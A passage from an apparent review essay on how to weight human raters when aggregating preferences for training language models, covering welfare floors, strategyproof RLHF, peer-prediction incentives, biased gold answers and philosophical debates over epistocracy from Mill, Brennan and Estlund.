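All three rows fit the minority's labels equally well. The comparisons contain no information about what counts as zero for each group, so someone has to decide that before the developer can say who is worst off.

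*MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes MaxMin-RLHF's training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. The paper proposes a rival method, so these criticisms may be biased, but it is hard to dispute that training several reward models takes more compute than training one.

Protecting the worst-off group makes less sense for factual questions. If one group believes that a dangerous drug combination is safe, its reward model will give correct warnings low scores, and a policy trained to protect that group will produce fewer correct warnings.

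### Setting a floor under everyone's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a less drastic protection that also has a definite zero. They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses at random between two outputs. The developer then maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^\top\psi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\theta_n^\top\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every person } n$$

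Here $\psi$ is the model's impact vector, $\theta_n$ describes person $n$'s values and $b_n$ is that person's floor. A floor of zero means nobody is worse off than under random choice. Other options are to let each person lose at most a fixed fraction of their maximum possible gain, or to use a max–min rule, which sets the floor as high as it can go for everyone at once.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is an ordinary weighted sum in which person $n$ has weight $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone above their floor. For anyone held at the floor, it measures how quickly total welfare would rise if the developer lowered the floor slightly.

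Suppose a model handles two topics equally often, and on both topics 90% of people want one answer while the other 10% want the opposite. Each person in the majority gains 1 point from getting their preferred answer instead of the other one, on either topic. Each person in the minority gains 4 points on the first topic and 1 on the second.

| | No floor | Floor of zero | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
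| Majority's answer on the first topic | 100% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Majority's answer on the second topic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Welfare of each majority member | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.150 |
| Welfare of each minority member | −1.250 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Average welfare | 0.325 | 0.169 | 0.150 |

The floor raises the minority's share of the effective weight from 10% to 20%. The minority then gets its way more often on the topic it cares about most, while the majority keeps control of the other topic. Average welfare falls by almost half, which is a large loss for protecting one person in ten.

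A floor does even more harm when people have nothing to trade. If there is only one topic and two people want opposite answers, any gain for one is a loss for the other. A floor of zero then forces the model to answer at random, even if everybody else agrees with the first person. A floor meant to protect people from the powerful can therefore give a veto to one person with unusual views. Letting each person lose up to 5% of their best possible outcome raises the probability of the majority's answer to only 52.5%.

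Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar result when they applied floors to a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences between language models' responses. Without floors, some people were worse off than under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or gave each person an equal chance of deciding. With floors, nobody fell below their floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people held at their floor.

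The paper charts the loss from floors but gives no percentage for it. It does give figures for the equal-chance lottery, which limits control differently, by letting each person decide the same share of requests. The table shows how much welfare the lottery lost compared with the model that maximised the total.

| Choices in the dataset | Average gap between the larger and smaller sides | Welfare lost |
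|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language models' responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

Giving raters perfectly equal control reduced welfare least on questions where people mostly agreed, so it reduces welfare most on divisive questions, where control matters most. The losses are measured in welfare rather than accuracy because the questions have no answer key.

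The developer can also limit how much welfare everyone else may lose because the model accommodates one person. People who reach that limit get less weight relative to the rest. Using this limit well requires good estimates of how each person's participation affects everyone else, which are hard to get. When the researchers split each person's answers into random halves and estimated the effects from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for language models' responses and 0.08 for the trolley problems.

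Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that weights, floors and tolerances concentrate power in whoever sets them. They argue that developers already make such choices implicitly in ordinary RLHF when they recruit raters, and that their method at least makes the consequences visible. They leave open who should make the choices.

### Different weights for different subjects

So far each rater has had the same weight on every subject. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time about medicines and 60% of the time about law, rater B is right 60% of the time about medicines and 90% of the time about law, and three other raters are right 60% of the time about both. Half the questions are about medicines and half are about law.

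| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head count | 78.6% |
| One log-odds weight per rater, based on average accuracy | 81.2% |
| Separate log-odds weights for each subject | 90.0% |
| Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in each subject, with 3 for the specialist | 89.0% |

Giving raters separate weights for each subject is much more accurate, but it lets rater A decide every medical question and rater B every legal one. A cap on each rater's average weight could miss this, because A and B each hold only 34% of the weight across the two subjects. Applying the cap within each subject stops A and B from deciding these questions alone and lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

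The developer also needs enough test questions in every subject. For a rater who is 90% accurate, a 100-question test measures accuracy with a standard error of three percentage points. Splitting those questions equally over ten subjects raises the standard error to over nine points in each subject, and a weight based on so few answers needs a lot of shrinkage.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as one subject. Romaniega Sancho describes an experiment in which people interpreted the same table of numbers, labelled either as results for a skin-rash treatment or as evidence about a gun ban. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin-rash version. On the gun-ban version, answers split along party lines, and the split was wider among people with greater numerical skill. A later replication also found the political bias but gave less clear evidence that numerical skill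 increased it. If the original finding is right, a developer who weighted raters by how well they interpreted medical statistics would give some of them too much weight on political questions.

### When two experts' answers don't fit together

Giving experts control over their own subjects can also produce contradictions, as Dietrich and List (2008) prove in *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation*. Their 2004 working paper describes two reasons for letting someone settle a question for the whole group: they have special knowledge of it, or it especially affects them. Under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more people or subgroups conflicts with the principle that the group should accept whatever all its members accept.

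In the two-drugs example, a clinician has the final say on whether the risk of a serious reaction is above 1%, and a patients' representative has the final say on whether a risk above 1% would be enough for the chatbot to advise against the combination.

| | The risk is above 1% | If the risk is above 1%, advise against | Advise against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Yes | No | No |
| Patients' representative | No | Yes | No |
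| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes, by the clinician's right | Yes, by the representative's right | No, unanimously |

Each person's answers are consistent. The clinician thinks the risk is high but acceptable, while the other two think it is low but would find a high risk unacceptable. The group's answers are inconsistent, because the first two answers imply that the chatbot should advise against the combination. If the developer trained a separate reward model on each column, the models would reward a chatbot for stating that the risk is above 1%, agreeing that such a risk calls for a warning, and then giving no warning.

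Equal weights don't prevent this kind of contradiction. If three raters judge three statements yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no, a majority accepts each of the first two statements and rejects the third. Conitzer and colleagues mention such logically inconsistent conclusions as a known danger of combining judgments naively.

One option is to stop requiring the chatbot's advice to match a conclusion that all the raters share. The developer asks them only about the risk and the threshold, then works out the advice from their answers, as the earlier calculation did with the clinicians' estimate and the patients' limits. This seems reasonable here because the raters all reject the warning for conflicting reasons, so their agreement is what Mongin calls spurious. But the chatbot will sometimes give advice that every rater opposes.

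Dietrich and List write in their abstract that special conditions on people's judgments or rights can also avoid the conflict. In the example, one such condition could be that the patients' representative and the third rater accept the clinician's estimate before answering. They would then both want a warning, and the unanimous "no" would disappear. The developer could encourage this by showing raters the experts' answers first, although raters who defer to the same expert also share that expert's mistakes.

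The developer could instead give people rights only over questions that don't constrain each other, such as the size of a dose and the tone of an answer. That works for some parts of a response, but the risk of a reaction and the advice to a patient will always be connected. A third option is to leave one question open. The chatbot could state the risk and explain that people disagree about whether it is acceptable. This suits a patient who wants to decide, but not one who wants a recommendation.

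The contradiction would also disappear if one person had the final say on both the risk and the threshold, since a single person's answers can be consistent. But that person would then also control the advice, and dividing the subjects was supposed to prevent such concentrated control.

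## Can raters or those who set the test manipulate the weights?

Caps and reserved seats work as intended only if raters report what they think and the test behind the weights is fair. Raters can misreport a preference to pull the result towards their own view. They can also raise their quality score by, for example, voting with the majority on questions they care little about. Whoever sets the test can choose questions that their own side answers well.

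### How a rater can gain influence

Suppose five raters score how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10. The developer averages their scores, weighting each rater by how often they voted with the majority on ten earlier yes-or-no questions. Four raters want a 4, and each voted with the majority eight times. The fifth wants a 7 and, answering honestly, agrees with the majority on six questions.

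| Fifth rater's behaviour | Weight | Reported score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 6 | 7 | 4.47 |
| Exaggerates the score | 6 | 10 | 4.95 |
| Votes with the majority on all ten earlier questions | 10 | 7 | 4.71 |
| Does both | 10 | 10 | 5.43 |

Voting with the majority also damages the data, because it hides the fifth rater's dissent on four questions and the developer sees more agreement than there is. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from peer review. A reviewer who is rewarded for agreeing with colleagues, and who expects them to accept nearly every paper, may mark a weak paper as acceptable. Paid raters who could lose work for disagreeing have the same incentive, even if they don't care how the model behaves.

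### Why strategyproofness restricts weighted rules

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If $f$ is the rule, $\theta_i$ is rater $i$'s true preference and $\theta_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports, this means

$$U_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ U_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every false report }\theta_i'$$

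A weighted majority vote between two outputs is strategyproof if the weights are fixed in advance, since voting for the output you like less can only help it win. It stops being strategyproof if a rater's vote affects their future weight, as it does in methods that infer quality from the labels themselves, such as Dawid–Skene.

With three outputs, raters can manipulate the result even when the weights are fixed. In the earlier Borda example, sixty raters ranked the outputs A, B, C and forty ranked them B, C, A, so B won. If twenty of the sixty falsely report A, C, B, then A and B tie, and one more false report makes A the winner.

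The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three outputs can win and raters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules that don't use chance are dictatorships. The log-odds weights for the panel of five are strategyproof under a weighted majority rule only because the best rater decides every outcome. Capping that rater's weight so that they no longer decide alone gives some rater a reason to lie in some cases.

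Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule as one where the other raters' reports determine your menu of available model behaviours, and the rule gives you your favourite from that menu. A weight that depends on your own reports can break this by letting you add to your own menu.

A developer could settle for a rule under which people gain little by lying, and test it by searching for lies that benefit the liar. But An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in machine-learned auctions, such searches can miss the most beneficial lie and so make a system look safer than it is.

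### Averages, medians and lotteries

Averaging reported utilities gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an example, restated here in terms of detail and warmth. Answer A has half a unit of detail and half a unit of warmth, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. If both are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so A wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins.

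Unequal weights don't prevent this. If the second rater has a weight of 1, the first rater's lie works at any weight between 2/3 and 2. Above 2, the first rater gets B without lying. A first rater with a weight of 0.1 can still get B by claiming to dislike warmth ten times as much as they like detail. Capping weights therefore does little unless the developer also limits how extreme a report can be.

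In the worst case, one rater who lies can eliminate almost all of the total welfare. Suppose ten raters each gain 0.1 from answer A, and an eleventh gains 0.01 from answer B. The eleventh can make B win by claiming to strongly like a feature of B that nobody cares about, which reduces total welfare from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a rater can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, by pretending that the current compromise would leave them worst off.

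Raters in ordinary RLHF only choose between outputs, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. A rater with a mild preference who would honestly pick one output 73% of the time might pick it every time to make the preference look stronger. Once all raters always pick their favourite, they can't exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training is then strategyproof, under the assumptions that make it equivalent to a lottery among raters. Training the model harder to maximise its score removes the lottery and can bring back the Borda problem.

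Raters have no reason to exaggerate under a median if each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose five raters ask for bluntness levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the rater who wants 7 reports 10, the average rises from 5.4 to 6, but the median stays at 5. Raters also have no reason to exaggerate under a weighted median, which is the level where the raters, counted from the lowest request up, reach half the total weight. If the rater who wants 7 has three times everyone else's weight, the weighted median is 7. Reporting 10 would move it to 9, which is worse for that rater.

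Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and follows that rater's choice. Lying can't help, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, and then an honest report gives them exactly what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this holds for any set of unequal chances, even if raters don't know them, as long as the chances don't depend on the reports. They also show that a single model can match the lottery's average effects as closely as the developer likes.

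| Rule | Can exaggeration pay? | With unequal weights fixed in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of reported utilities | Yes | Still open to exaggeration | One extreme report can decide the result |
| Median | No, if raters want results close to their ideal | Still resistant, but a rater with over half the weight is a dictator | Ignores how strongly people feel |
| Random dictatorship | No | Still resistant, with weights as chances of selection | Cannot choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite |

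Random dictatorship is also a poor way to answer factual questions. If each member had an equal chance of deciding, the panel of five would be right 68% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a head count. When preferences differ in strength, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of welfare has no upper limit. If 90 people gain 1 unit each from A and 10 people gain 100 units each from B, always choosing B produces 1,000 units, while letting a randomly chosen person decide produces 181 on average.

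### The cost of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, every strategyproof training method can fall to $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and a sixth answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Random dictatorship always picks one rater's favourite, however likely each rater is to be chosen, so total welfare is 1, while the sixth answer would give 4.95.

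Their proof turns any training method into a voting rule and then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, or a later version that covers lotteries. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much welfare a developer would usually lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare on the four datasets they studied, because the extreme disagreements behind their own worst-case result didn't arise.

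To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example by adding warmth without losing detail. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels, to estimate how much the rater values each feature.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the range of medians that these margins allow.
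4. Choose the policy that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in the range.

If the estimates were exact, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. The model would produce as much of a feature as possible if the median rater wanted more of it, and as little as possible otherwise. A rater who claimed to love a feature instead of liking it would not change the result. The same argument should work for a weighted median with weights fixed in advance, although Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result only for equal weights.

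With real labels, errors in the estimates can leave a small reward for lying. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains at most

$$\text{constant}\times\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels per rater. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do. Four times as many labels would halve the limit.

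The paper also bounds the loss of welfare when raters are honest. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of raters $k$ grows, but the other grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels from each rater. If the number of raters doubles, each must therefore give four times as many labels to keep the second part the same.

The first part relies on the claim that the median of many raters' values approaches their average, but this fails if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 90% of raters value warmth at −1 and 10% value it at 20. The average is 1.1, so more warmth would raise total welfare, but the median is −1 however many raters the developer hires. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly raters feel, so it also ignores strong feelings that are real.

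### Adjusting weights after each round

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use changing weights to encourage honesty. In each round, every rater states the probability that one response is better than another. The system trains on the weighted average, releases the model and observes which response customers actually prefer. It then updates each rater's weight:

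$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\,\big(1-\alpha\times\text{mean squared error of rater } i\text{'s probabilities}\big)$$

When raters are scored by squared error, a rater who wants as much weight as possible does best by reporting what they believe. If a rater believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30.

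Hao and Duan prove that with $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, the system's total error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The bound on the average excess per round falls towards zero as $T$ grows. With five raters and 100 rounds, it is 0.27 per round, which is more than the 0.25 error anyone would get by always answering 50%. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.027.

In Hao and Duan's simulations, more accurate raters received more weight, and the average excess error fell over time. It didn't fall with a plain average or a median. But the simulations used randomly generated rater opinions and customer preferences, so they don't show how real people would respond to the incentives.

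The median fails in this model because Hao and Duan assume raters want weight for its own sake. Each rater tries to give the median answer, so they can all settle on the same arbitrary number. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that raters care about how the final model behaves, which seems more realistic for people with an agenda. Such a rater could gain weight by forecasting honestly for many rounds, then lie in the last one, when there are no later rounds in which losing weight would matter.

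Honesty here also means reporting what the rater actually expects customers to like. A rater who thinks customers are wrong gains nothing by saying so. The method is a form of the multiplicative weights described earlier, so a single rater can also end up in control after many rounds.

### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Hao and Duan's method checks raters against customers' choices, whereas peer prediction needs only other raters' answers. Paying people simply for agreeing encourages conformity, so peer prediction schemes test for patterns that honest answers should produce.

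*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses three raters and three outputs. The first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. If A is better than B, the other raters are more likely to prefer C to B and A to C. A first rater who picks A gains two points if both other choices fit this pattern, loses two if neither does, and otherwise gets nothing. Picking B reverses these gains and losses. If each of the other choices supports an honest answer 60% of the time, the first rater earns an average of 0.4 points by answering honestly and loses an average of 0.4 by lying.

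This works if raters see noisy evidence about the same underlying ranking, but it can penalize honest answers when raters have different values. Suppose 70% of people rank the outputs B, C, A and the other 30% rank them A, C, B. A rater in the minority who knows this would lose 0.8 points on average by honestly picking A over B, and would gain 0.8 by lying.

In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues reward raters for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer on each pair in a ranking. Under their conditions, honesty is the best choice even for raters who dislike risk, and some raters can be more accurate than others. But each rater must expect a peer to agree with them more often than not, and raters who know they are in the minority can't expect that.

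Peer prediction can also reward groups for coordinating on useless answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) explains that these schemes always have an equilibrium in which the answers carry no information, and that in some simple cases this equilibrium pays more than honesty. Raters who would have been honest without payment might start to misreport. The 2024 scheme avoids this when all raters follow the same strategy, but it pays them the same if they all reverse their answers as if they are all honest.

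The Bayesian truth serum gives minorities more protection. Prelec (2004) proposed this method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters predicted, and accurate predictions also raise a rater's score. Suppose 30% of raters find a joke offensive, but the average prediction was 20%. The answer "offensive" scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)=0.41$, while "not offensive" scores $\ln(0.70/0.80)=-0.13$.

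Raters do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the joke offensive will usually expect more people to agree than the rest of the group expects, and so will expect that answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and that the group is very large.

In the experiments in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One third of the items didn't exist. Claiming to recognise the invented items greatly lowered a participant's score, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful.

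None of these schemes measures whether an honest rater has good judgement. Someone who sincerely believes a dangerous dose is safe can score well if that mistake is more common than people expected. In the joke example, the 30% score higher because others underestimated the size of their group, which is no reason to trust their judgement more on the next question. Payments also do little to discourage a rater who cares more about changing the model than about money.

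### Who writes the gold answers?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare peer prediction with random checks by a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. They show that checking some answers and paying a fixed reward for the rest gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and requires fewer checks. A developer could hide questions with known ("gold") answers among ordinary comparisons. But raters then have an incentive to match the evaluator, so the evaluator's standards matter a great deal.

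Suppose a test has 80 factual questions and 20 questions about values. Two groups of raters both get 80% of the factual questions right. A member of the first group writes the gold answers to the other 20, which match the first group's views 90% of the time and the second group's 30% of the time. The first group scores 82% and the second 70%, so their members get log-odds weights of 1.52 and 0.85. If the first group has 40 members and the second 60, the first wins every dispute between them by 60.7 to 50.8.

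No rater in this example has lied, so a strategyproof rule, which only protects against raters' false reports, wouldn't help. Because such a rule requires weights that don't depend on the raters' reports, it leaves more of the decision to whoever sets the weights beforehand.

A developer can influence the weights without writing any gold answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses performance gaps between models to decide how much to trust users' choices. Under such a signal, a user who prefers the weaker model's style could look unreliable. Filtering raters by consistency can also tilt the result, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that inconsistency in its two datasets was biased in direction rather than random.

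An auditor can detect this kind of influence by recalculating the weights with different parts of the test removed. Without the 20 questions about values, both groups score 80% and the second group wins by 60 votes to 40. The auditor could also have the groups take turns writing questions. If each group wrote ten of the 20, both would score 76%, but a third group that agreed with each set of gold answers only 30% of the time would score 70%. For factual questions, the developer can take the gold answers from later records, such as patient outcomes, instead of any group's opinion.

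Hidden checks can also catch raters who behave well only when they know they are taking a test. If a rater gives 40 false answers and the developer checks a random 5% of all answers, the developer has an 87% chance of checking at least one false answer. Such checks work only for questions with a right answer, because no check can prove that someone misreported a preference.

Auditors also have difficulty telling values from errors. The second group's low score on the 20 questions could reflect different values or a shared mistake about the facts. The auditor has to judge which it is, because removing the questions is fair if the group has different values but protects the mistake if it has made one. Publishing the test lets outsiders challenge that judgement but also lets raters learn the gold answers, while keeping it secret leaves the decision to the people who can see it. Rotating the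 authors doesn't help if they all come from the same company or profession, and an auditor who shares their views may not notice slanted questions.

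## Is unequal weight justified to those who count for less?

Even if an auditor removed every slanted question from a test, some raters would still score lower and have less say. They could accept their scores and still ask why a low score should give them less influence. Political philosophers have long argued over the same question about elections. Their arguments only partly apply to AI, because a government can force people to obey its decisions, while most people can stop using a chatbot.

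### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult should have a vote and that better-educated people should have several. He imagined two people who share an interest in some business but disagree about it. One has to give way, and Mill thought it would be worse if that were the person with better judgement. The argument covers only shared concerns. If a decision affects just one person, that person may follow their own opinion, even if someone else is much wiser.

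Mill also distinguished having less influence from having none. He wrote that anyone may feel insulted at having no voice, but only a fool resents that somebody else's opinion deserves more weight. On this view, giving raters less weight because of the quality of their judgments needs much less justification than giving them no weight because they failed a screening test.

Mill rejected wealth as a test for extra votes, because success depends more on accident than on merit. He preferred examinations, provided even the poorest could take them. Until good ones existed, he suggested using occupation. Employers, merchants and bankers would get extra votes after about three years in the job, and members of professions with a serious entrance examination would get them at once. He assumed that employers are on average more intelligent than labourers because they work with their heads. This assumption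 now looks like class prejudice, and later critics expect to find similar prejudice in any test of competence.

Mill's one firm limit was that the extra votes must never let the educated class outvote everyone else. Suppose ten people out of 100 get eight votes each and the rest get one. The ten hold 80 of the 170 votes, which is within the limit. But they need only six allies among the other 90 to win, while the 90 need 86 of their own to win without them. Mill's limit prevents outright control but still allows a tenth of the people to win most disputes.

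Mill relied on competent judges differently in his moral philosophy. He held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who has experienced both, and that if these judges disagree, the majority among them decides. Only people who have experienced both pleasures may judge, but their judgments count equally. A developer could follow this rule by asking people who have received bad news both bluntly and gently how they would prefer a chatbot to deliver it.

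### A right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the people who are subject to a decision. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, one believed a conspiracy theory, and one disliked the defendant's religion. He argues that enforcing these verdicts would be wrong even if the defendant were guilty or the same jurors had decided all their other cases well.

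Brennan generalises from this to a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to forcibly take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly change their prospects, because of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Voters decide who governs, so he applies the principle to them and proposes an exam that would exclude badly misinformed citizens from voting.

For raters, the principle gives a reason to exclude people below some level of competence, but no reason to give a rater who is 90% accurate more say than one who is 80% accurate if both are competent, as log-odds weights would. It also applies to each decision separately, so a good record doesn't excuse a label that a rater clicked without reading. It covers only important decisions that people cannot escape, so it would apply to a model that rules on welfare claims for a government but not to one that suggests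 birthday messages.

Brennan considers the objection that a group can be competent even if many of its members are not, and replies that the mathematical models behind it don't fit real democracies. Developers are in a better position to check whether the models fit their own panels, because they can measure a panel's accuracy on questions with known answers. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, a large enough panel of raters who are only slightly better than chance is almost always right, so excluding them for incompetence would achieve little. Brennan also replies that a verdict loses its authority if some of the jurors were racists. Measuring a panel's accuracy doesn't address that, because the defendant is objecting to the prejudice itself.

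Moraro (2018) argues in *Against Epistocracy* that Brennan mistakes competent voters for trustworthy ones. A pharmacist who knows a lot about painkillers could use that knowledge to favour one manufacturer, and a test of knowledge wouldn't detect the bias. Moraro also objects that bad voting doesn't affect all citizens equally. The same is true of bad labels, since a wrong answer about a drug matters most to the people who take it.

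### Why should the expert be in charge?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistaken inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

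Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund uses religion to show why expertise cannot be that basis. If knowing the truth were enough, the followers of whichever religion is true could rule everyone else, including people with sensible doubts about it.

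Estlund instead holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection cannot defeat a case for equality. But a view can qualify and still be wrong. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he conjectures that no way of sorting citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test.

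Estlund bases democracy on accuracy as well as fairness. A coin toss is fair, since everyone has equal influence over the result in that nobody has any. People want a procedure that takes account of their views because they expect it to do better than chance. In the jury comparison that Coyne borrows from him, a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth in a way that can be recognised from every qualified point of view. On this account, democracy has authority if it is more accurate than a coin toss and is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures.

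This leaves some room for quality weights. In the earlier two-drug case, the developer weighted clinicians' estimates of risk by how accurate each clinician had been on earlier questions. It is hard to think of a reasonable view that would reject records of what happened to patients as a guide to risk. It would be much harder to justify ranking patients by how sensible their attitudes to risk are, at least to the patients ranked lowest.

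Brennan replies that he needs to claim only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts for the sake of argument that a voting exam would fail Estlund's requirement, but points out that voting-age laws fail it too, since they exclude some capable 17-year-olds and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. He considers this a mild injustice. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as voting-age laws, and less unjust than rule by incompetent voters.

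The comparison with age is weak because everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, whatever their background, while some people might fail an exam all their lives. Brennan answers that almost anyone could pass with enough effort. A developer relying on this argument would have to let raters retake the test and pay them for their preparation time.

Other philosophers reject Estlund's requirement or do without it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that general acceptability doesn't rule out plural voting. *Authority and Expertise* opposes rule by experts on different grounds. It argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliable judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't expose them to very similar problems. Someone who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one may also be unable to tell a good pharmacologist from a confident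 fraud. Published records can solve this problem for doses, but not for contested moral questions.

### What else does a test select for?

Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy. The first is that reasonable people disagree about who the better judges are. The second, the demographic objection, is that even the better judges may have biases that make their decisions worse.

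Estlund raised the second objection in Cato Unbound, against the economist Bryan Caplan, who had found that education changes people's views on economics even after controlling for traits such as race and gender. He argued that educated people might share other traits that nobody had thought to measure, and that these could damage their moral judgement more than education improves it. He thought a reasonable citizen could suspect this, and that the suspicion was enough to defeat a claim to authority, though he didn't claim that it was true.

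In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens recast the suspicion as a general statistical problem called selection bias. Statins lower a patient's risk of heart disease, yet people who take them can have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients whose risk was already high. Similarly, knowledge can improve every voter's judgement even if the people who acquire it are worse judges for other reasons.

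Suppose raters judge whether people on low incomes could follow a chatbot's medical advice. Medical knowledge raises any rater's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and having struggled to pay for treatment raises it by 20. But 10% of those who pass a medical test have had that struggle, compared with 90% of those who fail.

| | Accuracy of raters who pass | Accuracy of raters who fail |
|---|---|---|
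| Never struggled to pay | 60% | 50% |
| Have struggled to pay | 80% | 70% |
| Average for the whole group | 62% | 68% |

A developer who gave extra weight to the raters who passed would favour the less accurate group, even though the test measures something useful.

Ingham and Wiens argue that without a direct measure of who votes correctly, nobody has good reason to expect voters who pass a test to do better than the average voter. They don't conclude that universal suffrage produces better decisions. A developer can sometimes get a direct measure of who judges correctly, for example by asking patients whether they managed to follow the advice. The objection is therefore weaker against weights based on a rater's record on the same kind of question than against weights based on degrees or general knowledge. It is strongest on questions of value, where there is no record to consult.

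Competent people can also fail tests. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who would fail a voting exam because she knows nothing about the candidates, but votes sensibly because she follows her well-informed sister's advice. Estlund notes that parents do badly in polls about health and education, though it would be rash to conclude that they make bad decisions about their children. A rater who can't recall a dose but always looks it up is competent in the same way.

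Another difficulty is knowing what other people want. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons, 2022) describes María Pía Méndez's argument that a well-informed but homogeneous group would lack reliable information about the preferences of less informed citizens. Knowing more about politics or medicine doesn't fill that gap, and a panel of similar experts may not notice it.

Brennan's main reply to the demographic objection is that it applies to democracies too. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) points out that richer citizens and ethnic majorities usually vote at higher rates, even where voting is compulsory. It ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged voters. The best two are forms of epistocracy, one that estimates what an informed public would want and one that trains a random sample of citizens before they vote. Compulsory and voluntary democratic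 voting come third and fourth. Plural voting, which Mill favoured, and restricted suffrage, which Brennan had defended, take the last two places. The ranking is a rough judgement, not based on measurements.

The reply does show that a head count isn't automatically neutral. If a developer counts all its raters equally but recruits mostly young graduates, their opinions will dominate. The natural remedy is to recruit a wider range of people or to weight the raters to match the population, and neither requires judging the quality of anyone's preferences.

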